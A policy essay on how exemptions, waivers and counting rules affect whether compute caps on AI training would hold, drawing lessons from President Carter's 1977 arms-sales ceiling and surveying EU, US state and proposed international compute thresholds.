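# Compute caps on AI training: how exemptions and waivers affect whether they hold

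## Compute caps, exemptions and the arms-sales ceiling of 1977

A compute cap forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computation. Several research groups proposed such caps in 2025 to slow or halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The idea is appealing in practice because the largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and a government can count chips more easily than it can judge what a finished model might do.

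Proposals for compute caps often allow exceptions, such as medical uses or a project that governments run jointly. If the exemptions are generous, a cap may restrain nobody who matters. But a cap without any may be impossible to keep once an ally, a company or a ministry has a good reason to exceed it. No government appears to have run a compute cap yet, so most of the evidence on how exemptions affect caps has to come from limits on other things. One with a long public record is the yearly ceiling that President Jimmy Carter placed on American arms sales from fiscal year 1978.

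### What training compute measures

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters (the numbers that make up the model). Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. This total is different from FLOP per second, which measures speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip, running at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A thousand such chips would need about a year at that speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in European law.

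Regulators like this measure mainly because it is available before training begins. A developer can estimate a run's compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, but nobody can test what a model can do until it exists. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify the figure, and that it rises with cost, so a rule based on it mostly leaves small developers alone.

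Compute also says something about capability, within limits. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute that goes into a model and the error in its predictions: more compute, combined with more data and more parameters, gives less error. Practical skills follow less smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, recounts that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic and that performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. (Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from the models.)

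The correlation also weakens over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, by a factor of about three each year on one estimate. Fine-tuning and other work after the main training run can bring gains equivalent to 5 or even 20 times more training compute. Developers can also use more compute when the model runs, for instance by having it generate many answers and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the possible size of this effect with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design and perhaps 10²⁴ in another that uses more compute when it runs. Some specialised models, such as those for biology, need very little compute.

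For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want to use compute as a first filter. Exceeding the compute threshold should bring a model to the regulator's attention, and tests should then determine which safeguards it needs. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, provided regulators can later lift any that prove unnecessary.

This advice fits poorly with a hard cap. A filter that catches a harmless model only makes the developer do some tests and paperwork, whereas a cap stops the model from being built, which gives the developer a fair complaint. Much of the demand for exemptions comes from such cases. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for a cap anyway because missing a dangerous model could be far worse. The institute wants to halt work towards superintelligence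 until it can be done safely. It argues that by the time anyone has measured a dangerous capability, containing the model may be impossible, and that the limit should be low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. How persuasive this is depends on how likely one thinks an uncontainable model is, but even someone who fully accepts the argument should expect a low cap to block many harmless projects.

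### Thresholds in law

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The rule may be a duty to report, a licence requirement or a ban, and the threshold is a cap only if the rule is a ban. The best-known thresholds in law all trigger duties, so they are not caps.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
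| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of "systemic risk"; duties to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data) | Duties to notify the government and share safety-test results and security measures | Revoked in January 2025 |
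| California, Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Duties of transparency, safety planning and incident reporting | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Duties of transparency, safety planning and incident reporting | Enacted; takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold without a new law. President Biden issued the American order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on taking office. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which had a 10²⁶ threshold, and later signed Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025 (Governor of California, 2025). Senate Bill 53 relies on disclosure. It leaves companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies the means to check their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026). Mondaq's *New York Finalizes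 RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the starting date of New York's law.

No hard compute cap appears to be in force anywhere, and the evidence for this is good for Europe and the United States. Ansari's survey of September 2026 covers the EU, federal American and British regimes and finds only obligations, not caps. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October, according to AFP's story in The Straits Times, *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. AFP also reported that in June 2026 Washington forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, but that order applied to particular models and did not limit the size of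 training runs. The evidence is less certain for China, where an early draft of an AI law used training compute as one sign that a model needed extra safeguards.

California may come closest to a cap, though it would limit an activity rather than an amount of FLOP. On November 18, 2026, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of experts that include a power to cap "recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI models to design their own successors (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The panel also wants developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*), and a numerical limit could one day apply to that figure. These are still only recommendations, and legislators cannot introduce bills until December 7.

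### Proposed caps

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds a hard compute cap in four of them. The other four focus on verification methods and leave the limit unspecified. The four with numerical caps all date from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues; *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement); *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre.

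| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Other strict limits | Lower tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Monitoring from 10²² FLOP, or from 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second |
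| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second |

The lowest and highest caps differ by a factor of a thousand and would have quite different effects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. A cap at that level would forbid companies to repeat training runs they have already done, such as the one for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times as much compute. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, though developers often keep their training compute private. If that figure is about right, the two highest caps would barely affect current training but would block the next increase in scale.

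The dispute behind that EconoTimes story is over a US threshold for safety rules, not a cap. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would burden small developers whose models are far less capable than the leading ones. His objection would be stronger against a ban at the same level.

A low cap is safer but also harder to police, even without exemptions, because fewer chips are needed to reach it. At the speeds the institute assumes, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With 10,000 chips, it would take a little over a day to reach 10²⁴ and more than three years to reach 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites and other methods can still find most facilities of about 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them, but that detection gets much worse below that size.

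### Exemptions, waivers and two types of limit

The proposals in the table set per-run caps, which limit the compute used for any single model. Under the 10²⁴ FLOP limit of Scher and colleagues, for example, one run of 2 × 10²⁴ is illegal, but ten runs of 5 × 10²³ could all be legal, although together they use more compute. An aggregate ceiling limits the total of many transactions or training runs in a period, usually a year, largely regardless of the size of each. Carter's limit of $8,551 million on arms transfers in fiscal 1978 was an aggregate ceiling.

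Either type of limit can have exceptions, and it matters who makes them and when. A standing exemption is a class of actors, items or purposes that the rule leaves outside the limit. For example, the agreement of Scher and colleagues leaves room for one covering self-driving vehicles. Drafters settle such an exemption in advance, usually without knowing who will rely on it.

A waiver is case-by-case permission to do what the limit otherwise forbids. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mentions a proposal under which a training run above the cap could go ahead on strong evidence that it was safe. Somebody has to judge that evidence each time, while the applicant waits for an answer. Waivers differ from the licences in the lower tier of the table, which cover activity that the rule allows on conditions.

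A separate problem is that the agreement of Scher and colleagues would let people keep using models trained before it took effect, including those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Exempting what somebody began or agreed before a rule took effect is called grandfathering. Because the cap is so far below the compute used to train the leading models, the companies that already own those models would hold a position that no newcomer could legally reach.

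### The arms-sales ceiling

Carter set out his policy in *Presidential Directive/NSC–13* of May 1977, which the State Department has published in full. He ordered a cut in the dollar volume of new commitments under Foreign Military Sales and the Military Assistance Program, the two programmes through which the US government sold or gave weapons to other countries. The total for fiscal year 1978 (October 1977 to September 1978) had to be lower than the total for 1977, and the goal was to cut it further each year after that. NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand were exempt, and Carter reserved the right to approve exceptions himself in "extraordinary circumstances". The directive was secret, but he announced the policy on May 19.

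The first ceiling, for fiscal 1978, was $8.551 billion. In a statement archived by the American Presidency Project, Carter reported that transfers under it had reached $8.54 billion. He then set the fiscal 1979 ceiling at $8.434 billion, a cut of 8 percent after inflation, and made the 1980 level depend on whether other arms-supplying countries also showed restraint. President Ronald Reagan replaced the directive in July 1981 with a policy that had no yearly ceiling.

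The ceiling is a useful comparison because, like a compute cap with exemptions, it had a numerical limit, a list of exempt parties, a process for making exceptions and officials who had to keep count. The directives, procedures and audits are public, so readers can see what happened to each part in practice. Carter also acknowledged in his directive that restraint by one supplier could achieve only so much while others kept selling, and any country that capped compute alone would face the same problem.

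Both limits also rely on rough proxies. The price of a weapon is a poor guide to the military power it adds, much as FLOP are an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Carter's directive supplemented the dollar ceiling with a rule that barred the United States from being the first supplier to bring an advanced weapon into a region if it would create a new or significantly higher combat capability there. Without adjustment, an arms ceiling gets tighter each year because inflation reduces what the money buys, while a compute cap gets looser because algorithmic progress increases what the same amount of compute achieves.

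The comparison is limited. The US government was the seller or donor in every transaction under the ceiling, so it would almost certainly have known about them. Private companies, however, train most large AI models on machines they own or rent, so a regulator would have to learn about a training run from the developer, a cloud provider or an inspector.

The most important difference is what each rule limits. The arms ceiling applied to total sales in a year, while most compute proposals apply to each training run. Under a yearly ceiling, one extra sale adds a little to a large total, and officials can make up for it by cutting sales elsewhere. A per-run cap has no total to bring back down. If a regulator lets one developer train a model at ten times the limit, stopping another developer's smaller run does not undo that, and the one model may be exactly what the cap was meant to prevent.

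## Setting the ceiling and deciding what counts against it

Anyone who sets a limit has to choose a unit, pick a number and decide what counts. Carter's officials also needed a baseline, because he had defined the arms ceiling as a cut from the previous year's sales. Mistakes in that baseline mattered more than the size of the cut they argued about. Compute caps avoid this problem by naming a fixed number of FLOP. But deciding what counts is harder for compute caps, because developers have several ways to build a capable model with little new training compute.

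### The unit and the baseline

Carter's ceiling on arms transfers limited the dollar value of new commitments, adjusted for inflation. His policy statement, as it appears in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Jimmy Carter Administration*, applied the ceiling to weapons and weapons-related items but excluded services and companies' direct sales under export licences.

In early 1978, about a third of the way through the ceiling's first year, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, sent him calculations in a *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Brzezinski started with fiscal 1977 sales to non-exempt countries and subtracted what the government had already promised or expected to need.

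| Item | Billions of 1978 dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline (fiscal 1977 sales) | 9.3 |
| Signed agreements and letters of offer awaiting signature | 2.4 |
| Ammunition, spare parts and support for weapons already sold | 1.2 |
| Small sales | about 1.6 |
| Military Assistance Program | 0.1 |
| Total committed or reserved | 5.3 |
| Remainder | 4.0 |
| Reduction, at 8 percent of the baseline | 0.74 |
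| Available for new weapon systems | 3.26 |

The figure for small sales is an inference. Brzezinski mentions an allocation for them, and the other commitments add up to $3.7 billion, which leaves $1.6 billion of the $5.3 billion total.

More than half of the baseline therefore could not be cut, even before Carter set the ceiling. The whole cut had to come from the remaining $4.0 billion, so reducing the total by 8 percent meant reducing the sales that officials could still decide by almost a fifth. A package of aircraft for the Middle East would probably use another $1.5 to $2.0 billion. Brzezinski thought it might reach $3.5 billion, more than the entire amount available for new systems.

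The reserves were also only estimates. If sales of ammunition, parts and support exceeded the $1.2 billion reserved for them, officials would have to give up new sales or break the ceiling. Carter drew an arrow to that figure and wrote, "Give firm orders to DOD [the Department of Defense] not to exceed."

### Five percent or eight

Carter's advisers disagreed about how large the cut should be. Brzezinski and the Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred 5 percent. Brzezinski thought the administration could promise 5 percent, deliver 6 to 8 percent, and probably keep up that pace in later years.

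The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted 8 percent, mainly because of inflation. Prices were rising by about 7 percent a year, so a real cut of 5 percent would have let sales rise slightly in unadjusted dollars (1.07 × 0.95 = 1.0165), while a cut of 8 percent would make them fall. A visible fall mattered because newspapers had just seized on a forecast of $13.2 billion for all arms sales, including those outside the ceiling, and some accused the administration of playing with the numbers. Brzezinski saw a risk to Carter's credibility if he missed the target or had to relax it later.

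The Defense Department and the White House budget office proposed a third option, with cuts of at least 5 percent in the first year and at least 10 percent by the end of the second. That would help officials plan and give other arms suppliers time to follow, but it would limit Carter's choices for longer.

Carter chose an 8 percent cut, which lowered the $9.3 billion baseline to a ceiling of about $8.55 billion. He used the same method a year later. His statement for fiscal 1979, archived by The American Presidency Project, includes the calculation.

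| Step | Millions of dollars |
| --- | --- |
| Fiscal 1978 ceiling | 8,551 |
| Add 7.2 percent for inflation | + 616 |
| The same ceiling in fiscal 1979 dollars | 9,167 |
| Subtract 8 percent | − 733 |
| Fiscal 1979 ceiling | 8,434 |

This is a cut of 8 percent in real terms, but the dollar ceiling falls by only 1.4 percent. The change in the dollar ceiling depends heavily on the inflation rate officials use. At 10 percent inflation, the same real cut would have raised it by about 1 percent.

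### Errors in the baseline

The calculation was sound, but it relied on inaccurate accounts. In November 1977 the Pentagon agency in charge of foreign military sales announced that its $9.9 billion estimate of total sales for fiscal 1977 was $1.4 billion too low. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the correction and reported in *Arms Sales Ceiling Based on Inconsistent and Erroneous Data* (1978) that the agency had treated price changes inconsistently and made other mistakes. The agency's year-end efforts to correct the records had largely failed.

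These errors had inflated the 1977 total for sales under the ceiling by $594 million. Carter's cut had looked like $695 million, but GAO put the real figure at $66 million, or less than 1 percent. (Correcting for the $594 million alone would leave $101 million, so the auditors must have made a further adjustment that their summary doesn't explain.) Carter's advisers had focused on the choice between 5 and 8 percent, a difference of about $270 million, which was less than half the size of the error.

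A second audit, GAO's *The Defense Department's Systems of Accounting* (1979), identified about $1.1 billion of errors and inconsistencies in the 1977 accounts and concluded that, with correct figures, Carter might have set the ceiling $420 million lower. The two audits differ somewhat, since correcting an overstatement of $594 million would have lowered the ceiling by well over $500 million. Even the $420 million figure implies that more than half of the announced cut was not a real reduction.

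Carter did not correct the baseline in the second year. He calculated the fiscal 1979 ceiling from the old ceiling of $8,551 million, so the error carried over. If the first ceiling had been $420 million lower, the second would have been about $414 million lower by the same arithmetic. In his statement, made more than five months after the first audit, he still described sales in 1978 as 8 percent below those of 1977.

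The White House knew it needed better records. In an earlier memorandum to the Secretaries of State and Defense, Brzezinski had ordered a new system that would record each signed letter of offer within five days, track sales above $100 million individually and estimate the smaller ones statistically. In the second half of each year, its monthly totals had to be accurate to within 5 percent. But 5 percent of the ceiling was about $430 million, more than half of the planned cut, so officials could have met the standard and still not known whether sales had fallen by 8 percent or by 3.

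Measuring the ceiling in dollars caused a smaller problem. The Defense Department could forgive some of a foreign buyer's costs, and GAO reported in another audit from 1978 that the sales figures under the ceiling excluded the forgiven amounts. In principle, the same weapon used up less of the ceiling if the government charged less for it. The effect was probably modest, because one of the main legal grounds for forgiving costs was to help standardise equipment in NATO, whose members were exempt anyway.

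Brzezinski's memorandum also required officials to count any addition to a signed agreement in the year the buyer made it. Without that rule, a government could have signed a modest agreement in one year and expanded it later without the extra weapons counting against any ceiling.

### What counts as training compute

If a cap applies to each training run separately, a developer can exceed it by training a model in stages. Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, stops, and some months later trains the same model with another 8 × 10²⁴. Both runs are legal, although the finished model has used 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

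*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines this and several other ways to get more capability out of less counted compute. It covers thresholds that trigger duties, but a cap would have the same gaps, and developers would have a stronger reason to use them.

| Technique | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
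| Fine-tuning: training a finished model further on selected data | Varies; each stage can stay below the threshold | Add the fine-tuning to the total once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute |
| Distillation and similar reuse: training a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times | Apply the rule to any model whose "teacher" was above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold |
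| Model expansion: adding new parts to a trained model and training those | 20 to 76 percent | Lower the threshold to match |
| Extra computation when people use the model | About 100 times, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra into training compute and add it |

The 15 percent line for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better in general. In the data they used, a model's prediction error varies by about 1 percent by chance, so they looked for a 2 percent reduction. Under the scaling law, that takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times as much compute, or 14.4 percent extra, which they rounded up. They did not want to count all fine-tuning because most of it uses less than 1 percent of the original compute and there is too much of it to track. At the end of 2024,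 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

Specific skills can improve with much less compute than this line allows. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, cites a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after fine-tuning that used about 2 percent of its original compute. If a cap is supposed to prevent a particular dangerous skill, 15 percent may be far too high.

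The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's limit on further training is a fixed 10²³ FLOP, which is strict for large models. Erben and colleagues estimate that one ordinary stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 percent of the compute used in the main training run. Repeating that stage on the same model would exceed the institute's limit, even if the resulting model were no more capable.

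Distillation raises a different problem, because a new "student" model learns from the outputs of an existing "teacher" and so benefits from compute that isn't counted in its own total. Pistillo and Villalobos worry that a company could train a large teacher, never release it, and sell only a student that sits below the threshold. Under a cap the large teacher would be illegal, unless it was trained before the cap took effect or under an exemption. One such legal teacher could then improve many other models, each of which stayed under the cap. The obvious fix is to forbid training students on the outputs of any teacher above the cap. This would be a serious restriction if people already used those teachers every day, and an inspector would need to know where each developer's training data came from.

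Training data generated by a model, called synthetic data, is harder to classify. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists generating it among the activities that count towards the threshold. Erben and colleagues would leave out the computation used to generate data sets that other developers could reuse. They would count computation only if it directly adjusts the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on that model's state at the time.

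Their example of computation that must count is the self-play AlphaGo Zero used to learn the board game Go. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹. A rule that counted only the learning would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Exempting the computation used to make reusable data makes sense for a public data set that many developers share, but it also gives a company a reason to shift as much computation as possible into making such data before the counted run begins.

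Counting all compute can overstate what a merged model can do. If a developer merges two models that it trained separately, their compute adds up but their abilities do not increase in proportion. Erben and colleagues also doubt that regulators can keep writing a special rule for each new technique, since developers may invent others within a year. They prefer a broad rule that includes computation by default and then allows exclusions. That seems right for a cap too, although each exclusion would give companies something to lobby over.

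Computation at the time of use is the least suited to being counted against a training cap. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might normally use about 10¹¹ FLOP for a request. If somebody spends 10¹⁴ FLOP on each request instead, the conversion that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would treat the model as if it had been trained with roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. A model that was legal when its developer trained it could become illegal because of how a customer used it. Regulators would also no longer know the figure before training begins. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that monitoring such use would be difficult, and add that the expense of heavy computation on every request may discourage developers from relying on it. It is probably better to leave this computation out of the cap and limit it separately, if at all.

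Even when everyone agrees on what counts, the totals can differ. A developer can multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time, or calculate the total from the size of the model and the amount of data. Erben and colleagues compared 23 estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend reporting both figures and using the geometric mean (the square root of their product). A difference that size hardly matters if exceeding the limit only means paperwork, but under a ban it can decide whether a run near the limit is legal, so the rule would have to specify a method in advance.

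### How a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic progress is likely to be a bigger problem than these differences in measurement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the usual estimate of a threefold gain each year from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. At that rate, a discrepancy of 1.4 times equals only about four months of progress.

If training efficiency triples each year, the same compute achieves 27 times as much after three years. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then do what took 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP when the cap began. To keep capability at its original level, a regulator would have to lower the cap from 10²⁵ to about 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP. A developer would then need 1/27 as many chips to reach the limit in the same time.

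Nobody knows the rate with much confidence. Three times a year is at the low end of current estimates, and the institute says more recent data suggest a much faster trend but doesn't give a figure. If today's leading models used about 10²⁷ FLOP, a developer under a 10²⁵ cap could match them after roughly four years at three times a year. At ten times a year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would take two years.

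Progress in training efficiency also weakens a cap before it takes effect. The institute expects its agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then achieve what takes 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP now. That range includes the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, which the institute describes as near the frontier. A cap set well below the compute used for such models today may therefore allow equally capable ones by the time it takes effect.

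One response is to slow algorithmic progress itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute combines its cap with restrictions on research, and the monitors of larger permitted runs would probably allow only algorithms that existed before the agreement. If this worked, the cap would loosen much more slowly. Inspectors would also have to examine how developers train their models as well as how many chips they use, and an improved algorithm is far easier to hide than a data centre. The institute admits that its numbers are a gamble on how much anyone could achieve with old algorithms, or with new ones developed illegally.

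Without such restrictions, a cap might even speed up the search for efficiency. Erben and colleagues point out that any compute threshold encourages techniques that use less compute. A cap would strengthen that incentive, because a company that could no longer improve its models by adding chips would have to find better methods. The size of this effect is uncertain because no country has tried a cap, but a regulator who assumed that efficiency would keep improving at its old rate could easily underestimate future gains.

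### Changing the number

A cap that is meant to hold capability steady needs somebody with the power to lower it. Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the European Commission this power over the EU's threshold. The Commission would use a delegated act, which it adopts itself but which the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to use this power.

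As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have changed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, although algorithms have improved a good deal since legislators chose it.

In 2025, Erben and colleagues advised the Commission to go the other way and raise the threshold to 10²⁶, because the existing one would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They accept that algorithmic progress is a reason to lower the threshold, but weigh this against the limited number of models that officials can evaluate properly and the possibility that society learns to cope with a capability that was once dangerous. They would use the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, regardless of what those models can do, and review it twice a year.

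These reasons carry different weight for a cap. A ban does not require officials to evaluate every model above the limit, so their workload is a poor argument for raising it, except where developers apply for waivers. Setting a cap too high is also harder to correct. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold, so it can still act when the threshold is too high. But if a regulator raises a cap too far, somebody may legally train a dangerous model, and lowering the cap afterwards will not remove that model.

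Erben and colleagues also suggest tying the threshold to the size of the largest known training runs, for instance by keeping it ten times lower. Under a cap, the largest new runs would be at or just below the limit, so setting each new cap ten times lower would soon forbid almost all training. Regulators would also need a baseline again, and would have to work it out from figures that companies often keep private. A schedule of reductions fixed in advance would avoid both problems, but it would require an assumption about algorithmic progress, and current estimates are too uncertain to set a schedule more than a year or two ahead.

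## Exemptions written into the rule

Lowering a cap does not restrict activity that the cap exempts. Carter's advisers argued over how far to cut arms sales under the ceiling, but they also expected total sales to rise because the growth was in sales the ceiling didn't cover. The drafters of a compute cap also have to decide what to exempt, and existing AI rules and proposals already contain many exemptions.

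A standing exemption can cover an actor, an item or a purpose. President Carter's ceiling on arms sales exempted actors by leaving out NATO members, and items by counting weapons but not services. The EU's AI Act exempts a purpose by leaving out military systems.

An exempt actor can buy or train as much as it wants, so the uncounted total grows with its demand. Officials can easily check which actors are exempt, but may not know whether those actors pass on what they obtain. An exemption for an item is open to everybody, which gives buyers a reason to describe or divide their orders so that they qualify. An exemption for a purpose depends on what somebody intends to do, which is hard to inspect and can change. This is a particular problem with AI, because fine-tuning can adapt a finished model to another use with a small fraction of its original compute.

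### What the arms ceiling left out

Carter's directive, as published by the State Department, exempted NATO members, Japan, Australia and New Zealand because of America's "special treaty obligations" to them. It would have been odd to promise to defend a country and then refuse it weapons because the year's allowance had run out. The exemption covered the directive's other controls as well as the dollar limit, so these countries could also be the first in their region to receive an advanced weapon. But their purchases had no upper limit, so a wealthy ally could rearm without sales being cut elsewhere. An ally might also resell what it bought. Existing law put conditions on resale, but the directive's new provision for ruling out resale altogether did not apply to these countries.

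Israel got a promise instead of an exemption. The directive committed the United States to "honor its historic responsibilities regarding Israel's security", and Brzezinski told the Cabinet that the policy now recognised Israel's special status. Sales to Israel still counted towards the cap, as the baseline that Brzezinski set out in *PRC Review of FY 1978 Arms Sales* left out only NATO, Japan, Australia and New Zealand. A promise like this keeps the total intact but gives one buyer priority, so a large Israeli order would leave less room for other buyers.

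Even for countries that were not exempt, the ceiling left out services, construction and companies' own sales. Carter (1977), in *Remarks on U.S. Arms Sales Policy*, justified leaving out the companies' sales on the grounds that export licences, existing law and executive policy already restrained them. Construction was presumably left out because a barracks is not a weapon, but a new air base may add as much to a country's military strength as some of the aircraft on it.

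Officials forecast total sales of $13.2 billion for fiscal 1978, against a ceiling of $8.55 billion. If they used the whole ceiling, these exemptions would cover about $4.65 billion, or 35 percent of the forecast. At those proportions, a real rise of about 15 percent in exempt sales would cancel the next year's 8 percent cut. Brzezinski attributed the expected increase in total sales to NATO purchases and to construction in Saudi Arabia, which was not an exempt country.

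The newspapers' charge of sleight of hand was only partly fair. Carter had announced the main exemptions along with the policy, and a rise in NATO purchases is not evidence that anyone was evading the ceiling. But he had justified the policy by citing a world arms trade of more than $20 billion a year, over half of it American. That trade included exempt sales, so readers could reasonably expect the American total to fall.

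*Conventional Arms Transfer*, Fasick's (1979) testimony to Congress for GAO, reported that total American arms sales reached their highest level in history in 1978. Fasick judged that the policy had so far done little to reduce American sales, requests from buyers or the world arms trade. The ceiling may still have had some effect, because sales to the countries it covered might have grown faster without it. But the record shows that officials could meet a ceiling while the arms sales that worried the public kept growing.

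### The limit on single commercial sales

Carter left out commercial sales, but Congress had already limited them separately. From 1976, a company could not sell $25 million or more ($35 million from 1979, to allow for inflation) of major defence equipment directly to a foreign government in one transaction. NATO members were exempt from the start, and Congress added Japan, Australia and New Zealand the following year. It also exempted commercial sales that carried out agreements between governments to produce weapons jointly.

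This limit is a closer parallel to a per-run cap than Carter's ceiling is, because it applied to each sale separately. It allowed large sales but required the buyer to go through the US government, where Congress had 30 days to review a major sale and could veto it. A sale to a non-exempt country also counted against Carter's yearly ceiling if it went through the government, but not if it was small enough to remain commercial. The limit therefore partly closed the gap left by the ceiling's exemption for commercial sales.

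GAO's *What Would be the Impact of Raising Or Repealing The Commercial Arms Sales Ceiling?* (1980) describes how buyers responded. Many disliked the government channel because reaching a contract took 9 to 12 months, compared with 1 to 4 months for a commercial sale. One country bought 235 armoured personnel carriers instead of 298 to deal directly with the manufacturer. Another wanted six helicopters but planned to buy them two at a time. A third needed six C-130 transport planes but bought two, with an option on one more in case Congress raised the limit. Splitting an order like this is much the same as training a model in stages that each stay below a per-run cap.

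The definition of what counted also left gaps. Equipment was "major" only if the US government had spent at least $50 million developing it or $200 million buying it, so a manufacturer that developed an armoured car with its own money could sell any number commercially. Most spare parts, support equipment and training did not count either. In 1979, $35 million would buy three C-130s or about 140,000 M-16 rifles, and it is not obvious that the planes needed closer supervision than the rifles.

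Still, GAO concluded that the limit had little effect on which channel buyers used. Companies rarely made such large sales themselves even before the limit existed. There were no commercial exports of major equipment above $25 million in fiscal 1975, and only six orders of that size in 1976. Many weapons contained parts that only the government could supply, and many buyers preferred its help with price and maintenance. Ten of the 14 manufacturers that GAO interviewed said the limit complicated their sales, but only a few claimed to have lost any. In fiscal 1978, commercial exports were $1.48 billion, compared with $7.7 billion in deliveries through the government.

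An exemption may look harmless because few people have a reason to use it. The commercial channel was only slightly attractive to arms buyers, mainly because it was faster. Under a strict compute cap, an exempt channel could be the only legal way for AI developers to build a leading model, and far more of them would probably try to use it.

### Exclusions in the EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties, so its exclusions weaken it less than the same exclusions would weaken a cap. Article 2 excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The Act still covers systems with both military and civilian uses.

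In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) counts the military exemption among the Act's flaws, along with weak enforcement against American companies. A military exemption would be a worse flaw in a compute cap, because governments are among the few actors that could pay for the largest training runs, and an outsider would have trouble telling a military language model from a civilian one by looking at the chips.

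Article 2 also excludes models developed solely for scientific research, as well as research, testing and development on any model before it reaches the market. The second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. These exclusions make sense in a law about products, since an unreleased model cannot harm customers, and they spare universities a lot of paperwork. In a compute cap, the pre-market exclusion would exempt nearly everything the cap was supposed to prevent, because all of the initial training happens before release. Aguirre similarly complains that the Act as a whole can keep a dangerous system off the European market but does not stop anyone from developing it.

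The open-source exemption is narrower. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its parameters and information about its architecture and use, does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The argument for the exemption is that publication already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain, and that open models help researchers and small companies.

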